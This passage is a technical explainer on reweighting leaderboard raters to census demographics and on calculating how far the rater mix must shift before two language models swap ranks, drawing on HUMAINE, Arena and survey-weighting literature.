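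No published study appears to have asked different demographic groups to compare the same answers and then ranked models by each group's preferences. A good first step would be to have older and younger raters judge the same stored conversations from HUMAINE, to see whether they still disagree about Magistral Medium.

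## Reweighting a rater pool to match the census

A leaderboard operator who knows raters' ages can correct for having too many young raters by reweighting the existing votes to match the census, without collecting more. Pollsters have long adjusted unbalanced samples this way, and HUMAINE applies the same idea to votes on language models. Arena's public votes don't include raters' ages, so nobody can reweight them by age.

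The correction makes the results less precise, and it only covers traits that the operator has recorded.

### Weighting by cells

Post-stratification has three steps:

1. Divide the raters into groups, called cells, using traits that the census also records.
2. In each cell, calculate the share of raters who prefer model A to model B.
3. Average these shares, counting each cell in proportion to its size in the target population instead of its size in the pool.

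The table uses invented numbers for a pool of 1,000 people who each vote once. The target shares are close to the real ones for US adults, which *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) puts at 29%, 33% and 38%, based on a Census Bureau survey.

| Age | Share of pool | Share of target | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 28% | 0.56 | 60% |
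| 35–54 | 40% | 32% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 10% | 40% | 4 | 40% |

In the pool, A wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% = 54% of the votes. With the target shares, A wins 0.28 × 60% + 0.32 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 48.8%, so B is ahead.

Weighting the votes gives the same answer. Each vote's weight is its cell's share of the target divided by that cell's share of the pool, so a vote from someone over 55 counts four times and a vote from someone under 35 counts just over half. To rank many models, the analyst multiplies each vote's term in the Bradley–Terry likelihood by the voter's weight and fits the scores as usual. Dividing each person's weight by the number of votes they cast stops the most frequent voters from dominating their cell.

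### What weighting costs

The weighted result relies heavily on 100 older people. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision, and the standard approximation is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 2,012.8 = 497, about half the actual pool. Intervals widen by a factor of √(1,000/497), or about 1.4. A's unweighted share is 54%, plus or minus 3.1 points, which looks like a clear lead. Its weighted share is 48.8%, plus or minus 4.3 points, so it's unclear which model is ahead.

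The older raters account for 79% of the variance in the weighted result, so the cheapest way to improve it is to recruit more of them. Another 300 people over 55 would reduce the margin of error from 4.3 points to 2.8, while 300 more in the pool's existing mix would reduce it only to 3.8.

Some analysts cap large weights instead. In this example, a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size to 79% of the pool but removes only part of the bias. A's share comes out at 51%, which wrongly puts A ahead.

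Reweighting reduces precision only slightly when the recruited sample is already close to the target. Pauketat and colleagues weighted 1,510 people from Prolific by age, sex and ethnicity, which gave an effective sample size of 1,269. They weighted a second sample of 1,099 people, from panels including Ipsos, on six traits and still had an effective sample size of 1,023. These reductions widen the intervals by 9% and 4%.

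### Redrawing weighted raters

The bootstrap that redraws people instead of votes can also produce rank intervals for a weighted ranking. After each draw, the analyst recalculates the weights so that the new sample matches the census, then fits the weighted Bradley–Terry model to its votes.

Recalculating the weights for each draw matters because the number of older people varies, from about 81 to 119 in most draws. Keeping the original weights would let the weighted age mix differ from the census, which would add to the uncertainty. In this example the uncertainty would rise only slightly, from 4.3 to 4.4 points, but the effect grows with the differences between groups.

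Tiny cells are a problem because a cell with three raters in a pool of 1,000 will be empty in about 5% of the bootstrap draws. Merging it with a similar cell avoids this. Weighting doesn't fix the bootstrap's poor coverage for tied models. But the analyst can use the same draws to calculate a standard error for the difference between any two scores, for use in Holm's pairwise tests.

### When only the totals are available

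Post-stratification requires the size of every cell. A statistics office might publish how many adults are under 45 and how many have degrees, but not how many are both. Raking needs only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals fit.

Suppose the target is 40% under 45 and 40% graduates, and the pool has 1,000 people:

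| Cell | Pool | After matching age | After matching education | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 400 | 267 | 188 | 200 |
| Under 45, no degree | 200 | 133 | 185 | 200 |
| 45 and over, degree | 200 | 300 | 212 | 200 |
| 45 and over, no degree | 200 | 300 | 415 | 400 |

Matching education disturbs the age total slightly, leaving 373 people under 45 instead of 400, but the errors shrink with each round.

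Raking preserves the relationship between traits in the original pool. The odds of holding a degree are twice as high for younger people as for older people, both in this pool and in the final column. If age and education were unrelated in the target population, the true cells would be 160, 240, 240 and 360, which add up to the same totals.

The error from raking on age and education totals depends on how the two traits combine to affect preferences. If 70% of younger graduates prefer A and everyone else is evenly split, raking estimates A's support at 54% when the true figure is 53.2%. If youth and education each add a fixed number of points to A's support, the error disappears, because average support then depends only on those totals.

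Pollsters also use matching, which selects respondents who resemble the members of a reference sample, and propensity weighting, which gives more weight to people who were unlikely to join the pool. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) compared these two methods with raking on more than 30,000 interviews with volunteers from three online panels. It concluded that choosing the right variables improved accuracy far more than using a sophisticated method.

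### When cells are almost empty

Each added variable divides the raters into more cells. HUMAINE's three traits produce 36 cells in the US and 60 in the UK, and Petrova and colleagues report a median of only 105 observations per cell. With 28 language models, each model appears in seven or eight comparisons in a typical cell, far too few for a ranking. Data can be sparse even when two traits are combined. For example, Black supporters of Reform UK provided 26 observations.

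Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this by replacing the raw result in each cell with a prediction. A regression estimates how preferences vary with each trait, pulling the estimates for small groups towards the average. The prediction for Black Reform supporters therefore draws on all the Black raters and all the Reform supporters, as well as the 26 observations in that cell. The analyst then averages the predictions, weighting each by its cell's share of the target population.

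The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018) that Pew's conclusion understated the value of such methods. The regression is valuable, in Gelman's view, because it lets the analyst adjust for more variables than raw cells would allow.

Prolific used the full method in a pilot for HUMAINE, in which 514 Americans each tried six chatbots. It collected each person's political affiliation, age, sex, ethnicity and education, and how urban their area was. The main leaderboard has a larger sample but adjusts only for age, ethnicity and politics.

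### HUMAINE's equations

HUMAINE's statistical model starts from a quantity η, the advantage of language model i over language model j for a particular rater:

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + α(uᵢ − uⱼ)

As before, θ is the score common to all raters, and α is 1/√3. Each u is now the sum of a model's three adjustments, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The three possible outcomes have these probabilities:

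P(i wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.22, two equal models tie 10% of the time, which is the actual rate for HUMAINE's question about the overall winner. With the same ν and an advantage of η = 0.2, i wins 54% of the comparisons, j wins 36%, and 10% are ties. Without ties, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with the scores doubled.

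This method treats a tie as a separate outcome instead of splitting it into two half-wins. It uses the same tie parameter, ν, for all raters, although people over 55 called a tie 12.5% of the time and people under 35 did so 9.7% of the time. Ignoring this difference probably has little effect on the order of the models.

Once Petrova and colleagues have estimated the parameters, they adjust each model's score to the population:

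θpop = θ + α(average age effect + average ethnicity effect + average politics effect)

Each average weights the groups by their census shares. Because the effects are additive, the formula requires only the census totals for each trait, as raking does.

The adjustment's effect on a score depends on the recruitment as well as on the size of the group differences. The statistical model centres the effects so that θ describes an imaginary population in which all the groups on an axis are equally large. For age, the US census shares are already close to a third each. Suppose a language model scores 60 chess points above its average with people under 35 and 60 below it with people over 55. Weighting to the US shares lowers its score by only 5 points. For ethnicity, white Americans are about 61% of the four groups combined, compared with the 25% that equal groups would give. A language model that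 scores 30 points below its average with white raters and 10 above it with each of the other groups therefore drops by 15 points, even though the gap between groups is 40 points rather than the 120 in the age example.

Averaging scores also differs slightly from averaging votes. Suppose 30% of people choose model A 90% of the time and the rest choose it 32% of the time. A receives 49% of the votes, but the average of the two groups' Bradley–Terry scores, weighted by size, predicts 53%, because strong preferences count for more on that scale. HUMAINE's group differences seem to be only a few percentage points, so the two methods should nearly always agree there.

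### What the 95.6% includes

The adjusted ranking puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first, ahead of DeepSeek's V3-0324, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models at that time. To get this figure, Petrova and colleagues drew thousands of sets of parameter values that were plausible given the votes. For each set, they adjusted the scores to the census and calculated each model's expected points from one comparison with each of the other 27, counting a tie as half a point. Gemini had the highest total in 95.6% of the sets.

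They published no ranking without the census weights, so we don't know how the weights changed the order. Prolific's article *HUMAINE* (2025), on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a probability of about 97% from an earlier run with 27 models. That run also used census weights, so comparing the two figures doesn't show the effect of weighting. The article reports that demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking, which suggests that Gemini would have led either way. Lower down, where many models were statistically indistinguishable, a shift of 5 or 15 points could easily change the order.

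Anyone could make the comparison, because the public data set lists each rater's country, age, ethnicity and party. The data set has since grown to 42 models, so a fair test would have to be limited to the original 28. The listed fields don't include a rater ID, so an outsider can't use them to resample raters instead of individual votes.

The 95.6% reflects uncertainty about the scores and the group effects, but not the possibility that the equations, the population shares or the assumption behind the weighting are wrong.

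### Missing interactions

HUMAINE's equations include no interactions between raters' traits, so being over 55 changes a model's score by the same amount for a Democrat as for a Republican. If older Democrats have distinct preferences, the equations can represent them only as effects of age in general or of being a Democrat in general.

Petrova and colleagues calculated the tie rate for each combination of two traits and measured how much of the variation the traits considered separately did not explain. In the US, the unexplained share was 7% for age with politics, and 41% for age with ethnicity and for politics with ethnicity. In the UK, it ranged from 29% to 50%.

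The differences behind these percentages are small and noisy. The biggest was 2 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, where the comparison included the cell of 26 observations. With a 10% tie rate, a cell of that size has a standard error of about 6 points. More importantly, tie rates measure how often people were undecided, not which model they preferred. Two groups could tie equally often and have opposite favourites, so the check neither confirms nor rules out interactions that affect the ranking.

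### Two countries and eight parties

The US and the UK have different parties and ethnic categories, so HUMAINE gives each country its own groups. A combined ranking also depends on how much each country counts. The US has about five times as many adults as the UK. Suppose a model is 10 points ahead of its rival among Americans and 20 points behind among Britons. It leads by 5 points if every adult counts equally, but trails by 5 if the two countries do. Petrova and colleagues don't state which rule they used. Prolific's article refers to "overall" leaderboards for the US and UK populations. A separate table for each country would avoid the problem. The choice becomes harder if more countries join, and Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes a pool that already includes participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa.

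The paper also gives no source or date for the party shares it used. Neither country's census records how people vote, so the political weights must come from polls, election results or party registers, which can differ considerably from each other and change within months.

Many raters in the public data have no party listed. The statistical model sets the political effect to zero for these raters, which treats them as an equal blend of every party. But people with no party may have distinct preferences, and in Britain an equal blend gives the Greens as much influence as Labour.

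### The people who didn't take part

All these methods assume that the people who took part resemble those in the same cell who didn't. If the 100 older raters are unusually fond of technology, a weight of 4 makes them count as 40% of the population but doesn't make them more typical of older people.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) state the assumption formally in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. The distribution of a rating Y, given the rater's traits X and the content judged V, must be the same in the pool and in the target population. This means the recorded traits have to capture every difference between the pool and the population that affects ratings.

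This is doubtful for paid panels. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey about AI to the two samples described earlier. After census weighting, the answers still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. Before weighting, 64% of the Prolific sample had held a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the other sample.

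Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap. They accounted for 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, and on several other measures they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. So adding more of the usual traits to the weights might not have helped much.

The 82% somewhat overstates the problem, because even small differences are statistically significant in samples of more than 1,000 people. The second sample also came from survey panels, so it doesn't perfectly represent the public. And having an opinion about AI policy is different from choosing between two answers. Still, HUMAINE recruits from Prolific, and a difference in experience that large could plausibly affect which answers people like.

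If experience with AI affected preferences, the error could be several points. Suppose that, at every age, people who have talked with an AI prefer model A 56% of the time and others prefer it 46% of the time. Model A would then get 52.4% in a rater pool where 64% have talked with an AI, but 48.9% in a population where 29% have. Weighting by age would not reduce this 3.5-point error.

The obvious remedy is to weight by experience with AI as well, which requires a reliable survey of how common that experience is in the population. Pew Research Center found some support for this approach when it compared nine online opt-in samples on 20 benchmarks. The sample with the lowest average bias was weighted by internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as basic demographics. Pew also cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often barely reduced bias and sometimes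 increased it. More recently, The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reported that an opt-in panel still differed from Pew's reference survey on volunteering and party after demographic weighting.

A rater pool full of experienced users is much less of a problem if the leaderboard is meant for people who already use chatbots than if it is meant for all adults.

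### Weighting people also weights their questions

When raters choose their own topics, weighting them by age can change a model's win rate even if all age groups agree about every answer, because giving older people more weight also gives their questions more weight. In the earlier topic example, model A won 60% of comparisons on technology and 45% on everything else at every age, but technology made up 60% of young people's questions and only 20% of older people's. If technology makes up 40% of questions among people aged 35–54, weighting the pool of 1,000 raters to match the census reduces technology from 48% of all questions to 38%, and A's win rate falls from 52.2% to 50.6%.

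This is the right result for someone who wants to know the model that adults would prefer for their own questions. A company whose customers will all ask about the same product should instead hold the mix of topics fixed and weight only for differences in taste.

Guerdan and colleagues weight each rating by how common that combination of person and text is in the target population, and they adjust for people who leave before giving a rating. But few combinations repeat, so some weights become enormous.

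The method combines weighting with prediction. A model trained on the human ratings predicts the ratings people in the target population would give, with help from an AI judge told to answer as a person with given traits. The method averages these predictions, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the real ratings. Only the predictions or the weights have to be right, because accurate predictions leave errors that average to zero under any weights, and correct weights make the added term cancel the bias in the predictions. The method still relies on the assumption that the recorded traits and content are enough.

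### Does weighting help in practice?

No published study appears to have weighted a leaderboard's votes and then checked the result against a proper sample of the public. The closest evidence comes from training AI systems on people's judgements.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people were strict, meaning more likely to call a tweet offensive, and half were lenient. The unbalanced pool had six labels per tweet from lenient people and three from strict people. PAIR divides each type's share of the population by its share of the pool, which gives weights of 0.75 for lenient labels and 1.5 for strict ones. It rescales these weights to 1 and 2 and includes each strict label twice. Eckman and colleagues then trained a classifier on each version of the data.

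With unbalanced labels, the classifier's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate as the two types of annotators differed more. Duplicating the strict labels restored the estimates' accuracy to about the level of a balanced pool. But the classifier's yes-or-no decisions were about equally good with every version of the labels. PAIR did not clearly improve results overall for hate speech, which was rarer, though there were signs of improvement on tweets that divided the annotators.

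A ranking is more like the yes-or-no decisions than the estimates. Weighting may correct a win rate by several points without changing which model is ahead, unless the two were already close. The simulation was also a best case for weighting, because only the type of person affected the labels, and the weights were based on exactly that trait. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the judgements.

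Duplicated labels add no information. The adjusted data have 12 labels per tweet but an effective sample size of 8, so an analyst who treated the labels as 12 separate opinions would get intervals that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.2.

In a second study, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama model on real ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. One version weighted all the ratings equally. Another weighted each person's ratings by their chance of being selected for a 145-person panel that matched US totals on seven traits. A third used only the ratings from one such panel. GPT-5.2 compared the versions' answers to 3,000 questions, judging them by principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write.

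The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel version beat it 62% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels improve training. This is doubtful because they also prove that the weighted version has the same objective as the average panel, so better representation can't explain why one panel did so much better. The training procedure might explain it, since all versions had the same number of training steps and the panel's 5,737 comparisons therefore came up about ten times as often as the full set's 57,750. However, the versions ranked in the same order when the panel version was trained for less time. A panel of 145 people chosen without quotas would show how much the smaller set matters, but no version was trained on one.

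The 52% is therefore the better estimate of what weighting achieved, and it is small. This may be partly because the panel matched the US in census demographics but not in location. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US, and 27 were in the UK.

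## How far the mix of raters must shift before two models swap places

Weighting a ranking to the census requires a target population and a count of the people in it. Often nobody has the count, or readers care about different populations. The alternative is to calculate the flip threshold, which is how far the mix of raters would have to change before two models swapped places. This calculation requires only the votes and the raters' groups, and readers can compare the result with whatever population they have in mind.

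### Deriving the threshold

A model's margin over a rival is its share of the votes minus the rival's. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of the pool and has a margin of d₁, and so on for the other groups, the overall margin is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Moving a share t of the pool from group a to group b lowers D by t × (d_a − d_b). The quickest way to erase a lead is therefore to take raters from the group with the largest margin and add them to the group with the smallest. The lead reaches zero when

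t = D / (d_max − d_min)

This is the flip threshold, provided that the most favourable group has at least that share of the pool to lose.

Suppose a pool is split evenly between young and old raters, and model X trails model Y by 4 points among the young but leads by 8 among the old. X then leads by 2 points overall. The threshold is a shift of 2/(8 + 4) = 16.7 percentage points in the mix of raters, so Y leads once young raters make up more than two-thirds of the pool.

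The threshold is also 16.7 points in the earlier example of programmers and other voters, although A led B by 10 points. Programmers favoured A by 40 points and everyone else favoured B by 20, a gap of 60 points between the groups, so the threshold is 10/60. It is the same because the lead and the gap are both five times as large. A big lead will survive any change in the mix of raters only if it is big compared with the differences between groups.

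Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, derives the same two-group result for trials of public policies, with the policy's effect in place of the margin. The derivation, like Guerdan and colleagues' weighting method, assumes that each group's margin stays the same when its share changes. That assumption would fail if, say, a site's young raters were mostly programmers and the young raters who joined later were mostly schoolchildren.

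### How precise the threshold is

With 2,000 votes in each group and no ties, each group's margin has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points, so X's margin among young raters could be anywhere from −8.4 to +0.4. The data therefore can't rule out that X leads in both groups, in which case no change in their shares could put Y ahead.

An ordinary "estimate plus or minus" interval doesn't suit a quantity that can be infinite. A better method tests every possible mix:

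1. Pick a share p of young raters and calculate X's margin at that share, p × d_young + (1 − p) × d_old.
2. Calculate its standard error, √(p² × s_young² + (1 − p)² × s_old²), where each s is the standard error of one group's margin.
3. Keep p if the margin is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.
4. Repeat for other values of p. The shares kept form the 95% interval for the flip point.

| Votes per group | X's overall lead, points | Share of young raters at the flip point | 95% interval |
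|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 ± 3.1 | 66.7% | 40% to no flip |
| 20,000 | 2 ± 1.0 | 66.7% | 58% to 76% |
| 200,000 | 2 ± 0.3 | 66.7% | 64% to 69% |

With 2,000 votes per group, the interval starts below the current share of 50%, so Y might already be ahead. With 20,000, the interval for the shift is 8 to 26 points.

A bootstrap gives similar information and is easier to extend to complicated cases. The analyst redraws the raters in each group and recalculates the threshold, recording "already flipped" if Y is ahead and "no flip" if X leads in both groups. With 2,000 votes per group, the first would happen in about 10% of the redrawings and the second in about 4%. If people vote more than once, redrawing people instead of votes again gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

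Spini recommends focusing on the lower end of the interval, because overestimating the threshold makes a result look safer than it is, which is a worse error than being too cautious. With 20,000 votes per group, the one-sided 95% lower bound is a shift of 9.7 points.

### When one model leads in every group

If the smallest group margin is above zero, every weighted average of the margins is too. One model then dominates the other across the groups, and there is no flip threshold because no mix of those groups can make the two swap places. This is the strongest result the method can give.

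Medical statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a treatment helps some patients and harms others. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes the Gail–Simon test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference has the same sign in every group. For X and Y, the test divides each group's margin by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for the groups that favour each model. The total is 12.8 for X, from the old raters, and 3.2 for Y, from the young. The smaller total is the test statistic, and with two groups it gives a p-value of 0.037.

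That is just significant at the 5% level, but only because the test is one-sided. The two-sided 95% interval for the young raters' margin includes zero, so the evidence that young raters prefer Y is borderline.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show dominance, since the groups may be too small to reveal a difference. To show that X leads in every group, an analyst has to test X's lead in each group separately and get a significant result every time. The analyst doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure rules out drawing the conclusion.

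Small groups also produce false reversals. If X leads by 8 points in all of ten groups and each group casts 200 votes, at least one group will appear to favour Y about 75% of the time. The formula then gives a finite threshold even though no change in the mix of raters would make the models swap places. Partial pooling, which Petrova and colleagues use in HUMAINE, can instead hide a real reversal in a small group.

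### More than two groups

In the previous section's weighting example, model A's margin over B was +20 points among people under 35, zero among those aged 35–54, and −20 among those over 55. A led by 8 points when these groups made up 50%, 40% and 10% of the pool. The youngest and oldest groups' margins differ by 40 points, so A's lead disappears when 8/40, or 20%, of the pool shifts from the youngest group to the oldest, making the mix 30%, 40% and 30%.

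The formula gives too low a threshold when the group most favourable to X is too small to supply the whole shift. Suppose three groups make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the pool, and their margins for X are +20, +5 and −4 points. X leads by 3.8 points, so the formula gives a threshold of 3.8/24 = 15.8% of the pool, but the first group is only 10%. Moving all of it into the last group leaves X ahead by 1.4 points. The rest of the shift must come from the middle group, where moving each rater has less effect, and it takes another 1.4/9 = 15.6% of the pool. The true threshold is 25.6%.

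Dividing the raters more finely can lower the threshold but never raise it. A group's margin is the average of its subgroups' margins, so the highest subgroup margin is at least as high as the group's and the lowest is at least as low. Splitting the young raters by education, for example, might show that young graduates favour Y by 10 points and other young people favour it by much less. A threshold therefore has no meaning without the list of groups used to calculate it, and thresholds from two leaderboards are comparable only if the leaderboards use similar groups.

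### Other ways to measure the distance

Counting the share of raters moved treats every point alike. Going from 10% to 30% old raters counts as much as going from 40% to 60%, although it triples the group in one case and adds half in the other. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, takes this into account. If the shares change from w to v, it is the sum over groups of

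v × ln(v/w)

The nearest flip on this measure comes from multiplying each group's share by exp(−λd), where d is the group's margin, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. λ is set to the value that brings the overall margin to zero. Every group's share changes a little, and the shares of groups with extreme margins change most. Spini proves that this gives the smallest possible divergence.

For the three age groups, the two measures find different flip points:

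| Mix | Under 35 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Share moved | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 50% | 40% | 10% | – | – |
| Nearest flip by share moved | 30% | 40% | 30% | 20 points | 0.176 |
| Nearest flip by divergence | 26% | 47% | 26% | 24 points | 0.166 |
| Census target in the example | 28% | 32% | 40% | 30 points | 0.321 |

For small shifts, the divergence at which two models swap places is approximately D²/(2V), where V is the variance of the group margins, weighted by the groups' shares. In the example of X and Y, D is 2 and V is 36, so the approximation gives 0.056, compared with an exact value of 0.057.

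Divergence is harder to picture than a share of raters, but it can be used to estimate how many raters a site would need to survey to detect a shift. At 0.057 per rater, the ages of 53 people from the new pool would on average provide 20-to-1 evidence that the mix had shifted to the flip point. A site that surveys few of its visitors could have trouble noticing a change that small.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) converts the divergence at which a result flips into a number between 0 and 1, exp(−divergence). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift reverses the result, and 0 means that no shift does. The paper applies this measure to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with almost identical regression lines and the same p-value, 0.002. The four s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0, so equally significant results can differ greatly in stability.

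The value for X and Y is 0.945. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, although they say the cut-off should depend on how much change the analyst expects. For two equal groups, 0.6 is very strict, because a lead passes only if it holds until one group makes up about 96% of the pool. Few narrow leads on a leaderboard would hold that long.

Another approach is to find the largest part of the existing pool in which the lead disappears. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) develops this idea for medical and policy studies. In the example, X and Y tie after half of the old raters are removed, which leaves 75% of the pool, two-thirds of it young. Because this approach uses only existing raters, it suits a site checking whether its result depends on one section of its audience.

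Measuring the shift by an average can be misleading. Spini gives an example of a policy that helps people with lower incomes and harms those with higher incomes. Its overall effect reverses when incomes are more spread out, even though the mean is the same. Similarly, if middle-aged raters preferred a different model from both young and old raters, a leaderboard's order could change while the average age of its raters stayed the same.

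### From one pair to a full leaderboard

The derivation uses only direct votes between X and Y. On a real leaderboard, the gap between them also depends on their results against every other model, and changing the weight of one group changes all the scores. The overall gap is therefore not a simple average of the groups' gaps.

Influence estimates, which the vote-dropping test uses for single votes, also provide a quick approximation for groups:

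1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much each vote adds to the gap θ_X − θ_Y.
3. Add up the estimates for all the votes cast by each group, and divide by the group's share of the votes. Call the result r.
4. Estimate the threshold as the gap divided by (r_max − r_min).
5. Refit the model with the groups reweighted to that point. If X is still ahead, move further, and if Y is ahead, move back, until the two are level.

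The totals in step 3 add up to zero before the division, because scaling every group's weight by the same factor changes nothing. Checking this sum is a handy way to test the code.

In the three-model example, A led B by 0.146. If programmers and other voters each cast half the votes on every pair and agree about C, the programmers' votes add 0.219 to the gap and the others' subtract 0.219. Dividing these by each group's share of the votes, one half, gives r = 0.438 and −0.438. These differ by 0.876, so the estimated threshold is 0.146/0.876, or 16.7 percentage points. A refit confirms that A and B are level when programmers' share of the votes falls by that much, from a half to a third.

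The approximation won't always be this good. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on machine-learning models by removing large groups of training data. The predicted effects correlated well with the real ones, but individual predictions could be far off, and the theory doesn't guarantee even the correlation. The estimate is therefore best used to choose which groups to examine, and the reported number is best taken from the refit.

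Oyarhoseini and colleagues add up the influences of all the votes involving one language model. They use the total to predict how the ranking would change if a site withdrew that model, then improve the prediction with one further step towards the exact fit. Grouping the votes by rater instead would require only a different label on each vote.

The calculation is even easier for HUMAINE, because its census-adjusted score is a sum of group effects weighted by the groups' shares. The gap between two models therefore changes linearly with the age shares, and the original formula applies exactly, without refitting, when score gaps replace margins. Calculating the threshold for each set of parameters that Petrova and colleagues drew would give an interval for the threshold and the probability that no change in the age shares would make the models swap places.

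### When the pool contradicts every group

In direct votes between two models, the pooled margin always lies between the group margins. The margin from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit can fall outside that range, because the groups may have judged different pairs. In this invented example, young raters like model C much more than old raters do. Young raters also judged most of the comparisons between X and C, while old raters judged most of those between Y and C.

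| Votes | Young | Old | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against C | 360–540 | 80–20 | 440–560 |
| Y against C | 30–70 | 630–270 | 660–340 |
| X against Y | 61–39 | 63–37 | 124–76 |
| X's lead over Y, chess points | +77 | +93 | −87 |

Both groups of raters prefer X to Y in direct comparisons, and X does better than Y against C in both groups. Yet the pooled fit puts Y 87 points ahead, because raters who dislike C judged most of the comparisons between Y and C. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

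Correcting for how often each pair meets doesn't solve the problem. If all three pairs get the same total weight, X moves ahead of Y, but only by about 5 points. The imbalance is in who judged each pair, and the correction doesn't use that information.

One can correct for this by fitting each group separately, or by including terms for the groups in a single fit, and then averaging the results using each group's target share. HUMAINE does this for age, ethnicity and politics. The correction matters there because separate tournaments gave each group a different mix of model pairs. Arena can have the same problem because its models arrive at different times. If its raters change over time, two models may have faced the same opponents but been judged by quite different groups of people.

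A flip threshold from a model fitted to all groups' ratings together can therefore reflect both the groups' preferences and the uneven pairings. Calculating each group's ranking beforehand shows whether the groups disagree at all.

### Traits that nobody recorded

A threshold for age covers only differences in the raters' ages. Raters may also differ from the target population in ways that weren't recorded, and we can calculate how strong such a difference would have to be to overturn a lead.

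Frank and Min (2007), in *Indices of Robustness for Sample Representation*, divide the target population into people like those in the sample and people the sample never reached. If the missing people make up a share π of the target and have a margin of m, the true margin is (1 − π)D + πm. It reaches zero when π = D/(D − m). For a 2-point lead, this gives:

| Missing people's margin for X | Share of the target at which the lead disappears |
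|---|---|
| −2 points | 50% |
| −10 points | 17% |
| −20 points | 9% |
| −100 points | 2% |

Frank and Min apply their method to a study of class sizes in Tennessee, where pupils in small classes scored 13.14 points higher on a reading test, with a standard error of 2.34. The result would remain statistically significant until nearly two-thirds of the classes were replaced by classes where size had no effect. The schools were volunteers from one state, so a sceptic can use this figure to say how different other schools would need to be to overturn the result. A much smaller change in the mix of raters would erase a 2-point lead on a leaderboard.

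*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) expresses the error as the product of two factors: how strongly the unrecorded trait affects the result, and how unevenly the trait is distributed between the sample and the target after any weighting.

Experience with AI could plausibly be such a trait. The two survey samples that Pauketat and colleagues compared differed on it by 35 points. If a rater pool and its target differed by that much, a 2-point lead would disappear if experienced users' margin for X were 2/0.35 = 5.7 points higher than other people's. Experienced users would then choose X only about 3 percentage points more often. In the example of X and Y, age has twice that effect. Comparing a hidden trait with a recorded one such as age makes it easier to judge whether the required effect is realistic.

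None of these calculations can detect a group that is absent from the pool. If every rater is a young programmer, the groups in the data may all prefer X, and the method will find no flip. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) explains that a varied sample tends to look less robust than a uniform one because it captures more of the disagreement, even though the amount of disagreement in the target population is the same. Dominance is reassuring only if the pool includes the kinds of people the reader cares about.

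In the most extreme case, an unrecorded trait could sort raters perfectly by their votes, giving one group a margin of +100 and the other −100. The threshold for a 2-point lead would be 2/200, so replacing 1% of the raters, all supporters of X, with supporters of Y would erase the lead. The vote-dropping test is similarly extreme because it also selects votes by their outcome, but it removes them instead of replacing them. With only two models, removing 2% of the votes has the same effect as replacing 1%.

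The same 2-point lead can have a threshold of 1 point if any shift is allowed and 16.7 points if only the age mix can change. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that when any shift is allowed, a very small one can usually reverse the sign of a result, and concludes that analysts should restrict the shifts they consider.

### How thresholds compare with real gaps

A pool recruited in equal thirds from HUMAINE's three age bands would be 5 points away from the age mix of US adults, well below the 16.7-point threshold in the example. Open sites may be much further away. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are younger and more educated than the general population. Arena doesn't publish its voters' ages, so nobody can compare its age gap with a threshold.

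If the gap in that trait is smaller than the threshold, closing it won't reverse the order. If the gap is larger, the order may reverse, depending on the direction of the shift. For example, raising the share of old raters by 30 points in the pool that judged X and Y would increase X's lead. When the target's shares are known, it is simpler to reweight the votes and see which model comes first. In the three-age example, moving the pool steadily towards the census target reverses the order 77% of the way there.

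Census data also understate the distance between two populations because they leave out traits such as experience with AI. To allow for omitted traits, Spini measures the divergence on census traits and increases it by an assumed proportion, which is a judgement but one that readers can see. When comparing participants in an Oregon health-insurance trial with people in other states, Spini tries increases of 0%, 20% and 100%.

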